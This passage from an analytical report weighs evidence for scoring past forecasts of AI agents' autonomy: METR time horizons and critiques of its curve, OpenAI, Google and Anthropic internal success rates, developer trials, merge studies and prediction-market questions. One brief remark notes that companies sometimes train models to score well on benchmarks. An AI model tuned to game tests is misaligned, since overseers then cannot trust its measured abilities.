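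METR had the same problem a month later with Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's next large model. METR (2026) tested it on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find a quick upper limit on its abilities, but could not find one. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before. METR judged it to be roughly on trend, based partly on additional evidence from Anthropic. From then on, finding an upper limit on a leading model's horizon required new tasks or the developer's own information.

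### The update of November 2026

METR's November update adds tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. It also adds tasks that are more open-ended and hard to score automatically. Task horizons are still growing exponentially on the long tasks with checkable answers, but results are weaker on tasks that require judgment.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of the judgment tasks. In one, the models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which is METR's own line of work. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

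One explanation is how companies train their models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to use when success is vague or takes months to see, such as when a scientist chooses a new line of research. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and critic of strong claims about AI, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

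When METR gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task in June, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and found it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. Much of the evidence came from a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, but said it was uncertain. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on the text.

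The evaluation-design result is hard to interpret without knowing how the same judges would have rated human proposals. METR's staff write evaluations for a living and might also reject most ideas from people outside the organisation. The philosophy task includes a human comparison, so it is better evidence that the models lag in judgment. Neither result establishes a task length at which models fail. An agent might be able to write software for a week and still be unable to make a good research decision that takes an experienced person ten minutes.

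A forecast that agents would spend several days building software from a specification can be scored against the verifiable tasks. Scoring a forecast that agents would do a researcher's whole job also requires assessing their judgment, because choosing what to work on is a large part of that job.

### Does the curve fit the data?

METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time a human needs, so going from three minutes to 30 adds as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend where the data require it. The spline was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task was on average hardly more difficult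 for an AI than a three-minute one. Elsewhere it was close to straight.

GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes lies inside the flat stretch. About three of the 7.1 doublings between GPT-4 and eight hours lie between 3.5 and 30 minutes, so they took much less improvement than the later ones. The growth of 2023 and 2024 therefore looks more impressive than it was, and extrapolations from those years relied partly on these easier doublings.

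To check that their curves were better, not just more flexible, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups. They fitted each method to four groups and used it to predict the results on the fifth, repeating this for each group. Both of their models did better than the straight-line method on all 12 measures they compared, including versions of the Brier score. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For the strongest AI models, the methods gave nearly the same curves, so the flat stretch hardly affects the date when agents passed eight hours.

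Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without expressing it as a length of time. They used item response theory, which estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. After rescaling, these ability scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), more closely than the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own improved curve did. METR's chart may therefore measure ability very well even where minutes of human work poorly describe what a model can do.

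The same analysis shows that an agent's runs at a given task usually all succeed or all fail. This happens in 83% of cases in METR's data, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. Running each task six times therefore adds little information, and the precision of a horizon depends mainly on the number of different tasks.

The worry from 2023 that small errors pile up over a long job implies that the chance of success shrinks exponentially with the task's length, which is a different curve from METR's. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both curves to AI results on a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. The two curves ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude, so a good fit does not show which process causes the failures. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reanalyses 41,629 runs from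 METR's first data release and 24,008 from the second. It argues that horizon curves cannot identify the risk of failure within a task, but that repeated runs of the same task can.

The curve also can't show where the trend is going. METR's original paper found that exponential growth fitted the data for AI models up to March 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth did. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable statistical models to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. They fitted the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Nguyen and Fithian add that tasks longer than a day may be unusually easy or hard relative to the time they take humans, which a straight line through the shorter tasks would not reveal. The doubling time is only a reasonable first guess for open forecasts dated 2027 or later.

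### Errors in the human times

A time horizon is only as accurate as the human completion times used to calculate it. METR treats these times as exact, although many are based on a few attempts, or on an expert's estimate because no contractor succeeded. ErnestScribbler's November 2026 check, which found doubling times to be stable, accounted for this uncertainty throughout the calculation. This widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%.

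The treatment of failed attempts matters more. METR averages only the successful attempts, so when half of the contractors fail a task, its human time comes from the other half, who are probably faster and more able. When ErnestScribbler also counted the failures, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. The possible shift by a factor of 2.3 assumes that every human time is off in the same direction by about as much as individual people differ. Applied to a horizon of 12 hours, it gives a range of roughly five to 28 hours.

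An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number would barely affect the doubling time, because it moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test one possible source of such an error, that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, and agents have improved faster than METR's trend line shows.

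Random noise in the recorded task times has a different effect, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* distinguishes two kinds. If a contractor has a slow day, for example, the recorded time scatters around the true one, which distorts the estimated link between task length and success. If an expert rounds a guess to "eight hours" for tasks whose true times scatter around eight, the link is unchanged. METR's data probably contain both kinds. The first kind tends to make the fitted curve too flat, so for a model that solves most of the tasks, the curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length.

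METR's contractors start each task without prior context, so its time horizons are too long if the comparison is with an experienced employee. For a forecast that agents would do "a day's work for a senior engineer" to be met, the METR horizon would have to be longer than eight hours, although nobody can say exactly how much longer.

METR measures time horizons at a fixed 50% success rate, which doesn't account for people failing at long tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes to measure the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than the contractors who provide the human baseline. That horizon has doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. On this trend, models would overtake people on tasks of all lengths in 2026 or 2027. The measure is closer to what people mean by "as good as a human", but it is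 too fragile to decide whether a forecast came true. It depends heavily on how often the contractors failed, and a contractor may give up because the pay doesn't justify another day's work.

### What a horizon does not mean

Agents write code more quickly than people, look fewer things up and are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works alone for eight hours. It also does not mean that the agent can do everything a person does in eight hours. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of economically valuable work, so a horizon measured on software tasks is weak evidence of how well agents can do bookkeeping or run a shop.

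The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They have clear instructions and a program scores the result, while real work involves other people and standards that no program can check. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks. Their results also dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Naam's comparison with internal company data is consistent with that finding, since horizons there were far shorter than the benchmarks imply.

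An agent is also expected to fail half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, which is too often for dependable work, and METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many very short tasks, for which accurate human times are hard to get. A single broken task could also distort the result, because a 99% success rate allows only one failure in 100 attempts. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. If so, forecasts about dependable agents can use METR's doubling times, but they should expect those agents to reach a given horizon later than the 50% trend implies.

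The idea of a task horizon may stop working for tasks of several weeks. Cotra argues that a one-hour debugging job is hard to divide, whereas a month of software work usually breaks down into pieces that several people can do at once. In an extreme case, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could carry out projects of any size, with some of them managing and others doing the work. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on large projects rely on an understanding of the whole that written plans don't capture, and dividing a six-month project well enough might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need. On that scale, a project that one person could finish in a month might count as a task of a week or two, so a 2023 forecast of "month-long tasks" could come true when measured by one person's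 time well before it did when measured by a team's.

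## What agents finish in real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, so checking a forecast that agents would do somebody's job also requires data on what agents finish when people give them real work. The fullest data come from AI companies that track how their own researchers use agents. Smaller studies cover programmers' working time, the code that software projects accept, and freelance jobs.

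### OpenAI's unassisted success rates

OpenAI published two reports in 2026 on how its researchers use coding agents. *Research acceleration* (6 September) describes the method, and a second report with the same main title (18 November) updates the results. The figure that matters most for forecasts is the share of delegated tasks that an agent finished without anyone stepping in.

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), that share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

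These task lengths are estimates of how long a person would need. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify whether each attempt succeeded. OpenAI counted only tasks whose real outcome it could establish, and its chart of success rates omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. These filters probably favour the agents, because tasks with clear outcomes tend to have clear instructions. The November comparison uses an updated method, so its percentages are not directly comparable with September's.

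In the September data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, so counting assisted successes as well would more than double the success rate for tasks of that length. An agent that needs one correction during a six-hour job is very useful to a researcher, but it doesn't fulfil a forecast of unassisted completion. A researcher may also step in when the agent would have recovered by itself, and the unassisted rate counts that as a failure.

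Researchers also choose what to delegate. If they expect an agent to fail at a task, they will do it themselves, and the failure never enters the data. As agents improve, researchers may delegate harder tasks, which lowers the success rate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise since March. OpenAI's September report found that researchers delegated longer and more high-level tasks over time, which is some evidence that they weren't just picking easier ones.

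Success also depends on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The remaining 75% of inference and serving tasks include some that an agent finished with help, so *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (Udinmwen, 2026) is too harsh in describing this as a 75% failure rate.

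METR's success curve can turn the percentages for the two task lengths into rough time horizons. The geometric midpoints of the two bands are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, exactly one doubling apart. In October, the odds of success fell from 0.85 to 0.54 over that doubling, a drop of a bit more than a third, which is close to the slope METR found for Claude Opus 4.6. Extending the line in both directions gives these estimates:

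| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted success, two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unassisted success, four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 h 15 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

A line through two points is a crude fit. The 80% figures are much less certain than the 50% ones because they lie far below the shortest task in the data. The 50% horizon grew about 2.6-fold in seven months, or one doubling every five months, which is close to METR's pace, but it is much shorter than METR's horizon. o3 reached two hours on METR's benchmark in April 2025, so by this estimate unassisted work inside OpenAI was about a year and a half behind the benchmark. If the 50% horizon kept doubling every five months, it would reach eight hours in mid-2027.

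OpenAI also publishes measures of activity, which grew faster but are weaker evidence for scoring forecasts. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent usage a day at list prices, and agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. An agent stuck in a loop adds to both numbers. Researchers still complained in interviews about "AI slop" and poor research judgment, and very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. Falling attendance at office hours, where teams help colleagues fix their experiments, is a more modest sign that agents are useful. Several teams noticed the drop in 2026, and one stopped holding sessions.

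In September, OpenAI also announced that it had built an automated research intern, but the company's definition of an intern allows for human direction.

### Google and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

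That leaves 12% of changes that agents made alone, which can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 46%. A code change can be a one-line fix or a week's work, and Google's figure isn't broken down by length. Google also counts steering as human involvement, even if the agent wrote every line. The figure does show that "AI writes most of our code" is a very different claim from "agents do our programming unaided", and a forecast of the first kind came true well before the second.

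In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term there covers AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug new models. His claim is compatible with the October report, since agents can help a lot while 88% of code changes still need a person. The October figure is better evidence for scoring forecasts of unassisted work because it comes from a count and measures something close to what those forecasts describe.

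Anthropic's index measures the share of the company's AI research and development work that Claude leads. The Rundown AI reports that this share was 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index weights tasks by human working time, and Claude provides some of the ratings. The growth is fast, but supervised work doesn't fulfill a forecast of unassisted completion either.

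### The developer trials

The internal data measure how often agents succeed, but not whether they save anyone time. METR tested that in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for years, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

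The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster. After the trial they still believed it had made them about 20% faster, although it had slowed them down. People can therefore be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, which is a reason to distrust surveys in which workers estimate their own gains.

The trial tested programmers using AI assistants on large projects they knew extremely well, not agents working alone. Someone new to the projects, such as one of METR's contractors, might have saved time on the same tasks. Still, the result is a useful check on forecasts for 2025. The best models of early 2025 had a 50% horizon of about an hour on METR's benchmark, yet tools built on such models slowed down experienced people on tasks that took an hour or two.

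METR's follow-up, *Progress Report* (2026), covers December 2025 to February 2026 and, unlike the first trial, reports that newer models speed developers up materially. In the raw data, tasks took about 18% less time with AI for programmers who had also been in the first trial, and about 4% less for new recruits. Neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect.

METR thinks the trial underestimated the gain because its design had stopped working. Some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they didn't want to do them by hand, so the trial lost the tasks on which AI helped most. Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once, so the time each task takes no longer measures how much a person gets done. If three agents work on three tasks for two hours while the programmer moves between them, recording two hours per task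 would hide most of the gain.

METR has been exploring other methods, including automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts. Based on the trials so far, AI assistance appears to have slowed experts down on familiar projects in early 2025 and sped them up by early 2026, though nobody has measured the speedup well.

### Code that maintainers would merge

Automatic tests check whether code works, but a project's maintainers also care whether it's readable, well tested and consistent with the rest of the code. In a small 2025 METR study of 18 tasks from open-source projects, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' own tests about 38% of the time, but a human reviewer judged that none of its solutions could be merged into the project without more work.

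In a larger study published in March 2026, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR asked four maintainers of three projects from the SWE-bench test to review 296 proposed code changes (pull requests, or PRs) written by AI agents. To check how strict the maintainers were, METR also had them review human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only about two thirds of those. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agents' changes that had passed the automatic tests.

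The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents because they had a single attempt in the study, while a human contributor can read the reviewer's comments and try again. Some of the rejected changes might have needed only a few minutes of revision. But a forecast of unassisted completion sets a stricter standard than ordinary practice, because a reviewer's comment is a form of help. The result means that the pass rate on such tests could be about twice the rate at which agents produced finished work.

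*FrontierCode 2.0*, a benchmark that the coding-agent company Cognition launched on 27 October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in the comparison that Anthropic published with the model in November. Leading models had by then passed 90% on SWE-bench Verified, so they still fall well short on a standard closer to professional review. As evidence about real work, FrontierCode falls between METR's time horizons and OpenAI's internal data, because its tasks are chosen beforehand and not delegated by researchers.

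### Freelance and office work

Most of the evidence so far concerns software. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI introduced in October 2025, covers a much wider range of jobs. It consists of 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The projects had taken the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of about 29. Human judges compared the agent's files with the freelancer's and decided whether a client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good.

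At launch, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects (six of 240), and GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7%. By METR's curve, GPT-5 had roughly a 25% chance of succeeding on a 12-hour software task. Stricter judging explains part of the gap, but most of it comes from work that software benchmarks leave out, such as checking by eye whether a 3D model or an animation looks right.

These scores are good evidence against any forecast that agents would do freelancers' projects by 2025. But they are more than a year old, and agents have improved greatly on every other measure described here, so the scores are poor evidence about late 2026.

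In a more recent test, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave agents jobs that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards used for human work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65% on the scoring rubric. In an earlier attempt in February, AI failed all the tasks that a senior researcher tried to hand over.

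The 65% is the average share of the rubric met, not the share of jobs finished. A research plan that meets two thirds of the requirements may still be unusable if the missing third is essential. The figure shows large progress since February, but it doesn't give the completion rate needed to judge a forecast that agents would complete office tasks unaided.

Hong and colleagues suggest why benchmark scores are higher than such results. Benchmark designers often base the difficulty on what the last generation of models could do, and prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Companies also sometimes train their models to do well on the tests. Real tasks require models to gather context that nobody has written down for them.

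### The dispute over Naam's ratios

In November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam published ratios of 33 and 41 between time horizons at 80% success on benchmarks and those inside OpenAI and Google. Ratios this large would change the assessment of many forecasts, since a factor of 33 is the difference between a working day and a quarter of an hour.

Naam estimates the internal horizons from the success rates that OpenAI and Google published for tasks of different lengths. He puts the benchmark frontier on 1 September at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. OpenAI's two published bands imply 16 minutes, which is close enough to 12 to confirm that the low internal numbers aren't an artefact of his method.

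The benchmark half is less direct, because METR has no firm horizons for the newest models. Naam estimates the horizon METR would find from each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number. The ratios of 33 and 41 use the ECI scores of the models the companies' staff were using, while the ratios of 133 and 177 use the score of the best model available anywhere.

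Naam attributes the gap to benchmark design, because tests that a computer can grade tend to leave out messy work. He doesn't blame the forecasters, who had no field data when they built their models, and he says some of their predictions were stunningly accurate. But he thinks the data now show that the time horizons in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, are more than a hundred times too long at 80% success. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than predicted.

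An addendum to the post discusses three criticisms: that ECI may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible.

The ECI criticism affects the larger ratios more than the smaller ones. METR's last well-measured 80% horizon was 1 hour 10 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Doubling that every 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate, gives about 5.4 hours in October, which is 27 times Naam's 12 minutes, so his ratio of 33 is plausible. A ratio of 133 implies an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours by September. To reach that, the horizon would have had to double about every month and a half, much faster than METR's trend, so the ratios of 133 and 177 look too high.

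Impossible tasks could greatly lower the estimated 80% horizon. Researchers sometimes ask for things that can't be done, such as finding a bug that isn't there, whereas METR removes broken tasks from its suite. If 15% of OpenAI's delegated tasks had no solution, the October success rates on the rest would be 54% and 41%, and the implied 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to about 34. That would halve the gap, which would still be more than tenfold.

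The human times differ too. METR uses contractors who are new to a project, while an estimate for an OpenAI researcher might assume someone who knows the code. If so, the same job would count as longer on METR's scale than on OpenAI's. Applying ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 for errors in the human times puts Naam's ratio of 33 between about 14 and 76. These differences, some impossible tasks and some unnecessary interventions could together explain much of the ratio, but they would all have to shift it in the same direction to explain nearly all of it.

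The Anthropic criticism is harder to assess because the company hasn't released comparable data, which Naam faults it for. But METR got access to internal data and estimated in November that Anthropic's progress on clearly defined benchmark tasks was 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged AI assistance the likely cause of most of the speed-up.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, written two weeks before Naam's post, works out what that would mean for researchers. Overall progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power, so if computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Better algorithms depend on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these two inputs matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square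 of the speed-up in algorithms, or roughly four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

A tenfold speed-up may be compatible with agents that reach 80% success only on 15-minute tasks. An agent that fails half the time at a three-hour job can still save a lot of work if failures are easy to spot and several agents run at once. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits Cotra's estimate, but METR's first trial of programmers showed that such reports can be badly wrong. METR's own estimate also rests on benchmark scores, so Naam's objection to benchmarks applies to it too, and METR had no control group.

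Naam is right that a benchmark horizon is not the length of job an agent will finish unattended in an office. His claim that progress in real work is far slower has weaker support. In OpenAI's data, the implied 80% horizon hardly moved between March and October, but the 50% horizon doubled in about five months. The 80% figure relies on extrapolation at the edge of the data, while the 50% figure is better measured and roughly agrees with METR. For most forecasts, the safer conclusion is that field performance at 50% success trails the benchmarks by perhaps a year and a half in software and AI research, and by a longer, unknown period in other work.

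### Which yardstick to use

Benchmarks are suitable for scoring forecasts about what agents can do on defined, checkable tasks, but forecasts about what they will do in real jobs need field evidence. For example, whether "Companies will hand day-long programming jobs to agents and get them back finished" comes true depends on vague instructions, existing code and the customer's standards.

METR's software time horizons also can't be used to judge forecasts about legal or office work, even if those forecasts concern only ability. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the clearest signs of faster progress in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, and cautions that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way.

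| What the forecast describes | Evidence to use | Latest results |
|---|---|---|
| Completing checkable software tasks of a given length | METR's 50% horizon | About 12 hours in February 2026, at least 16 in April |
| Completing them "reliably" | METR's 80% horizon | 1 h 10 min in February 2026 |
| Doing employees' software or research tasks unaided | OpenAI's unassisted success rates | 46% for two to four hours and 35% for four to eight, October 2026 |
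| Writing code that a project would accept | Merge studies and FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, November 2026 |
| Doing paid projects outside software | Remote Labor Index, Epoch AI's test of its own work | 2.5% of projects in October 2025; 65% of the rubric in October 2026 |

If a forecast gives no success rate, 50% is the fairest default because it treats both kinds of evidence alike. If it uses words such as "reliably" or "replace", the threshold should be at least 80%. If it mentions human supervision, successes that needed human help can also count. In OpenAI's data, counting them changes the result by more than a factor of two for the longer tasks.

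Many forecasts from before 2024 don't make clear which kind of claim they are. The scorer should then apply both measures and keep the verdict if they agree. For example, a forecast might give a median date of early 2026 for agents that "do a day's work on their own". It would be on time by METR's measure, because the 50% horizon passed eight hours in February, but too early by OpenAI's internal data, because unassisted success on tasks of four to eight hours was still only 35% in October. Such a forecast can't be scored unless the rest of the text makes clear what the author meant.

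OpenAI's comparison starts in March 2026, so there are no such field data to check forecasts for 2024 or 2025. Benchmarks can still show that many of those forecasts were too early, since agents that fail at tidy, well-specified tasks of a given length won't succeed at messier ones of the same kind and length. But success on benchmarks doesn't prove that agents can do the messier tasks, so confirming a forecast about real jobs takes field evidence.

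## Scoring the questions on forecasting platforms

Metaculus and Manifold hosted most of the public questions about AI agents before 2024. Metaculus staff settle the questions on their site. On Manifold, people trade with play money, the price of a "yes" share serves as the crowd's probability, and each market's creator settles it. Hardly any questions on either site specified a task length. Most were about general intelligence, computer code or earning money, so only a few help show how long forecasters expected agents to work alone.

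### Metaculus' general AI question

People who quote "the Metaculus date" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the range of human abilities, usually mean the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, which opened on 23 August 2020. Under its criteria, which Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* copies, one unified system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to unmask it, and must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car from instructions, using a suitable robot body. It must also average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions from many fields and do well on coding problems at the first attempt.

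These criteria barely test long tasks. The conversation lasts two hours, but it consists of short replies and needs no plan. An interview-style coding problem takes a person about an hour. Assembling the model car would take a hobbyist many hours, but a robot could fail at it solely because of poor dexterity. Completing a month of software work would therefore not be enough to resolve the question, and a system that met all the criteria might still lose track of what it was doing in a week-long project.

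The crowd's median has moved a great deal. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar's report on a 2022 forecasting tournament, gives it as 2040 on 31 October 2022. The later figures come from Metaculus.

| Date of forecast | Median date for general AI |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2040 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 |
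| December 2026 | April 2030 |

At the end of 2023 the median forecast was probably in the early 2030s. That forecast and the 2040 one are both still open. In December 2026 Metaculus still listed the question as unresolved, with about 1,900 forecasters.

The median forecast date moved three years later between February and October 2025. Over roughly the same months, METR's 50% horizon for the best models rose from about one hour to more than two. If forecasters had been thinking mainly about long tasks, the date should have moved earlier. New participants may explain some of the shift, since the number of forecasters grew from about 1,500 to 1,800. Either way, the date is a poor guide to what people expected of agents, although forecasters list reliable chains of more than 50 agent steps among the developments that could change it.

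Some people think the criteria are too easy. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* stood at 76%. Its creator worried that a rigid model that couldn't learn new skills might pass. Only seven people traded in the market, so its price reflects just a few opinions.

Metaculus has a second, easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, which the user Anthony (2020) wrote in January 2020. Its median forecast was 2028 in October 2022 and 11 December 2026 by December 2024. Its criteria don't include a long task either.

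### Questions about programs that write programs

The oldest question, Metaculus' *When will programs write programs for us?* (2016), gives the clearest result. It opened on the last day of 2016 and closed to forecasts at the start of 2020. The median forecast was 16 November 2026, with a one-in-four chance of a date before late March 2023. Metaculus resolved the question with a date of 7 July 2021, more than five years before the median. OpenAI published its paper on Codex, a model that wrote short Python functions from plain descriptions, on the same day. If that paper settled the question, the programs involved would have taken a person minutes to write, so the miss shows that forecasters underestimated AI coding, but it doesn't show what they thought about long jobs.

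A companion question from about the same time, on when AIs would "program programs that can program AIs", is closer to autonomous research. To qualify, an AI must be able to build a general-purpose programming system that can itself write a speech-transcription system from scratch. The median forecast from a crowd of 626 was April 2028, with half of the probability between March 2026 and February 2033.

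Forecasters disagree about whether AI has already met this condition. On a lenient reading it has, because a modern coding model can download public datasets and write a standard training script of under 100 lines, first for a coding model and then for a speech model. Running the scripts would take a lot of computing power, but the criteria require only that the system could do it. On a stricter reading, "from scratch" means inventing a new design, which fits the question's background text about AI systems that improve on themselves. The forecast can't be scored because the condition could mean either an afternoon's work with familiar tools or a research project.

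*When will a free and public AI be able to write working programs* (LordNPython, 2023) set the longest task in any of these questions, a program of at least 50,000 lines of code. A programmer finishing 100 lines a day would need 500 working days to write that many. The question opened on 13 June 2023 and drew 38 forecasters, whose median was 28 July 2026. Metaculus annulled it in June 2024, so it has no official result. Anyone scoring it anyway would first have to decide what counts as a "working" program and whether a free model with a daily usage limit counts as free.

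By contrast, Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level coding problems* (2021) has a precise success rate and a median forecast of 2027. But each problem needs a single answer, so the forecast is about short, difficult tasks.

### Questions that followed Auto-GPT

Auto-GPT's release at the end of March 2023 prompted the first questions specifically about agents. Metaculus' *Before July 1, 2023, will an agentized-LLM system improve itself?* (2023) opened on 3 May, when "agentized LLM" was another name for an AI agent. The crowd of 226 gave this a 1% chance, and the answer was no. The crowd's Brier score is 0.0001, almost perfect, but anyone who expected nothing dramatic in eight weeks would have done as well.

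Another question, Metaculus' *When will an agentized LLM system like Auto GPT be first reported* (2023), was about the first report of someone using such an agent to do serious harm. It opened on 14 May and closed to forecasts within a month. The median of its 43 forecasters' predictions was 5 May 2024. The result will not show how long agents could work, because an agent can do serious harm in a few minutes if someone gives it a password it shouldn't have, and it can work usefully for a week without hurting anybody.

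*On AutoGPT*, an April 2023 post by the blogger thezvi, reported that the program had so far accomplished almost nothing, apart from some market research that GPT-4 could largely do anyway. The post also discussed a suggestion from Amjad Masad, head of the coding company Replit, that the ultimate test for an agent is to make money. Earnings are easy to check and hard to fake, and making money usually requires many different steps. It also depends on luck and competition, so an agent might earn nothing after a month of competent work.

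Manifold's *Will an AI autonomously earn more than $10,000 not through financial trading* required an agent to earn the money before 2026, starting with at most $100 and an instruction as vague as "go and earn money". The creator ruled out trading and gambling because, with enough agents, one of them will get rich by chance. Theft didn't count either, but the agent could hire people. In December 2025 the price was 11%.

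The other market was based on a July 2023 article by Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, which proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Manifold's *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln* allowed 12 months, a more generous limit than Suleyman's, and set a deadline of August 2026. People could carry out steps that the law reserves for humans, but the AI had to make the final decisions. The price was 15%, which would give a Brier score of 0.02 if the answer is no. The market's creator described Suleyman as the head of Inflection, a post he left in March 2024, so the market opened between July 2023 and March 2024, possibly shortly after the cut-off.

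Metaculus' *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, "Go make $1 million"* (2024) opened in April 2024, so it misses the pre-2024 cutoff. Its forecast of about 18% is only slightly higher than Manifold's, even though its 2030 deadline allows more than three extra years.

### Two markets on finished websites

The pre-2024 markets closest to long, unassisted work were about websites. Manifold's *Will AI be able to generate an interactive web front-end* opened before SWE-bench came out in October 2023 and had a deadline at the end of 2024. Given a description of the rest of a web application, an AI had to write the front-end, the part that users see and click on. The code had to be at least 2,000 non-trivial lines, written with no human help and to the standard of a senior developer, and the AI had to succeed at least 80% of the time. A job of that size would probably take a person several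 days. The market specified its task in more detail than almost any other forecast from the period.

Trades visible in the comments were made at prices between 28% and 47%. The creator settled the market at 25% in January 2025, explaining that nobody had built a benchmark for web development and that he could not yet test OpenAI's o3, which had scored 71% on SWE-bench. He thought AI was on the edge of the capability.

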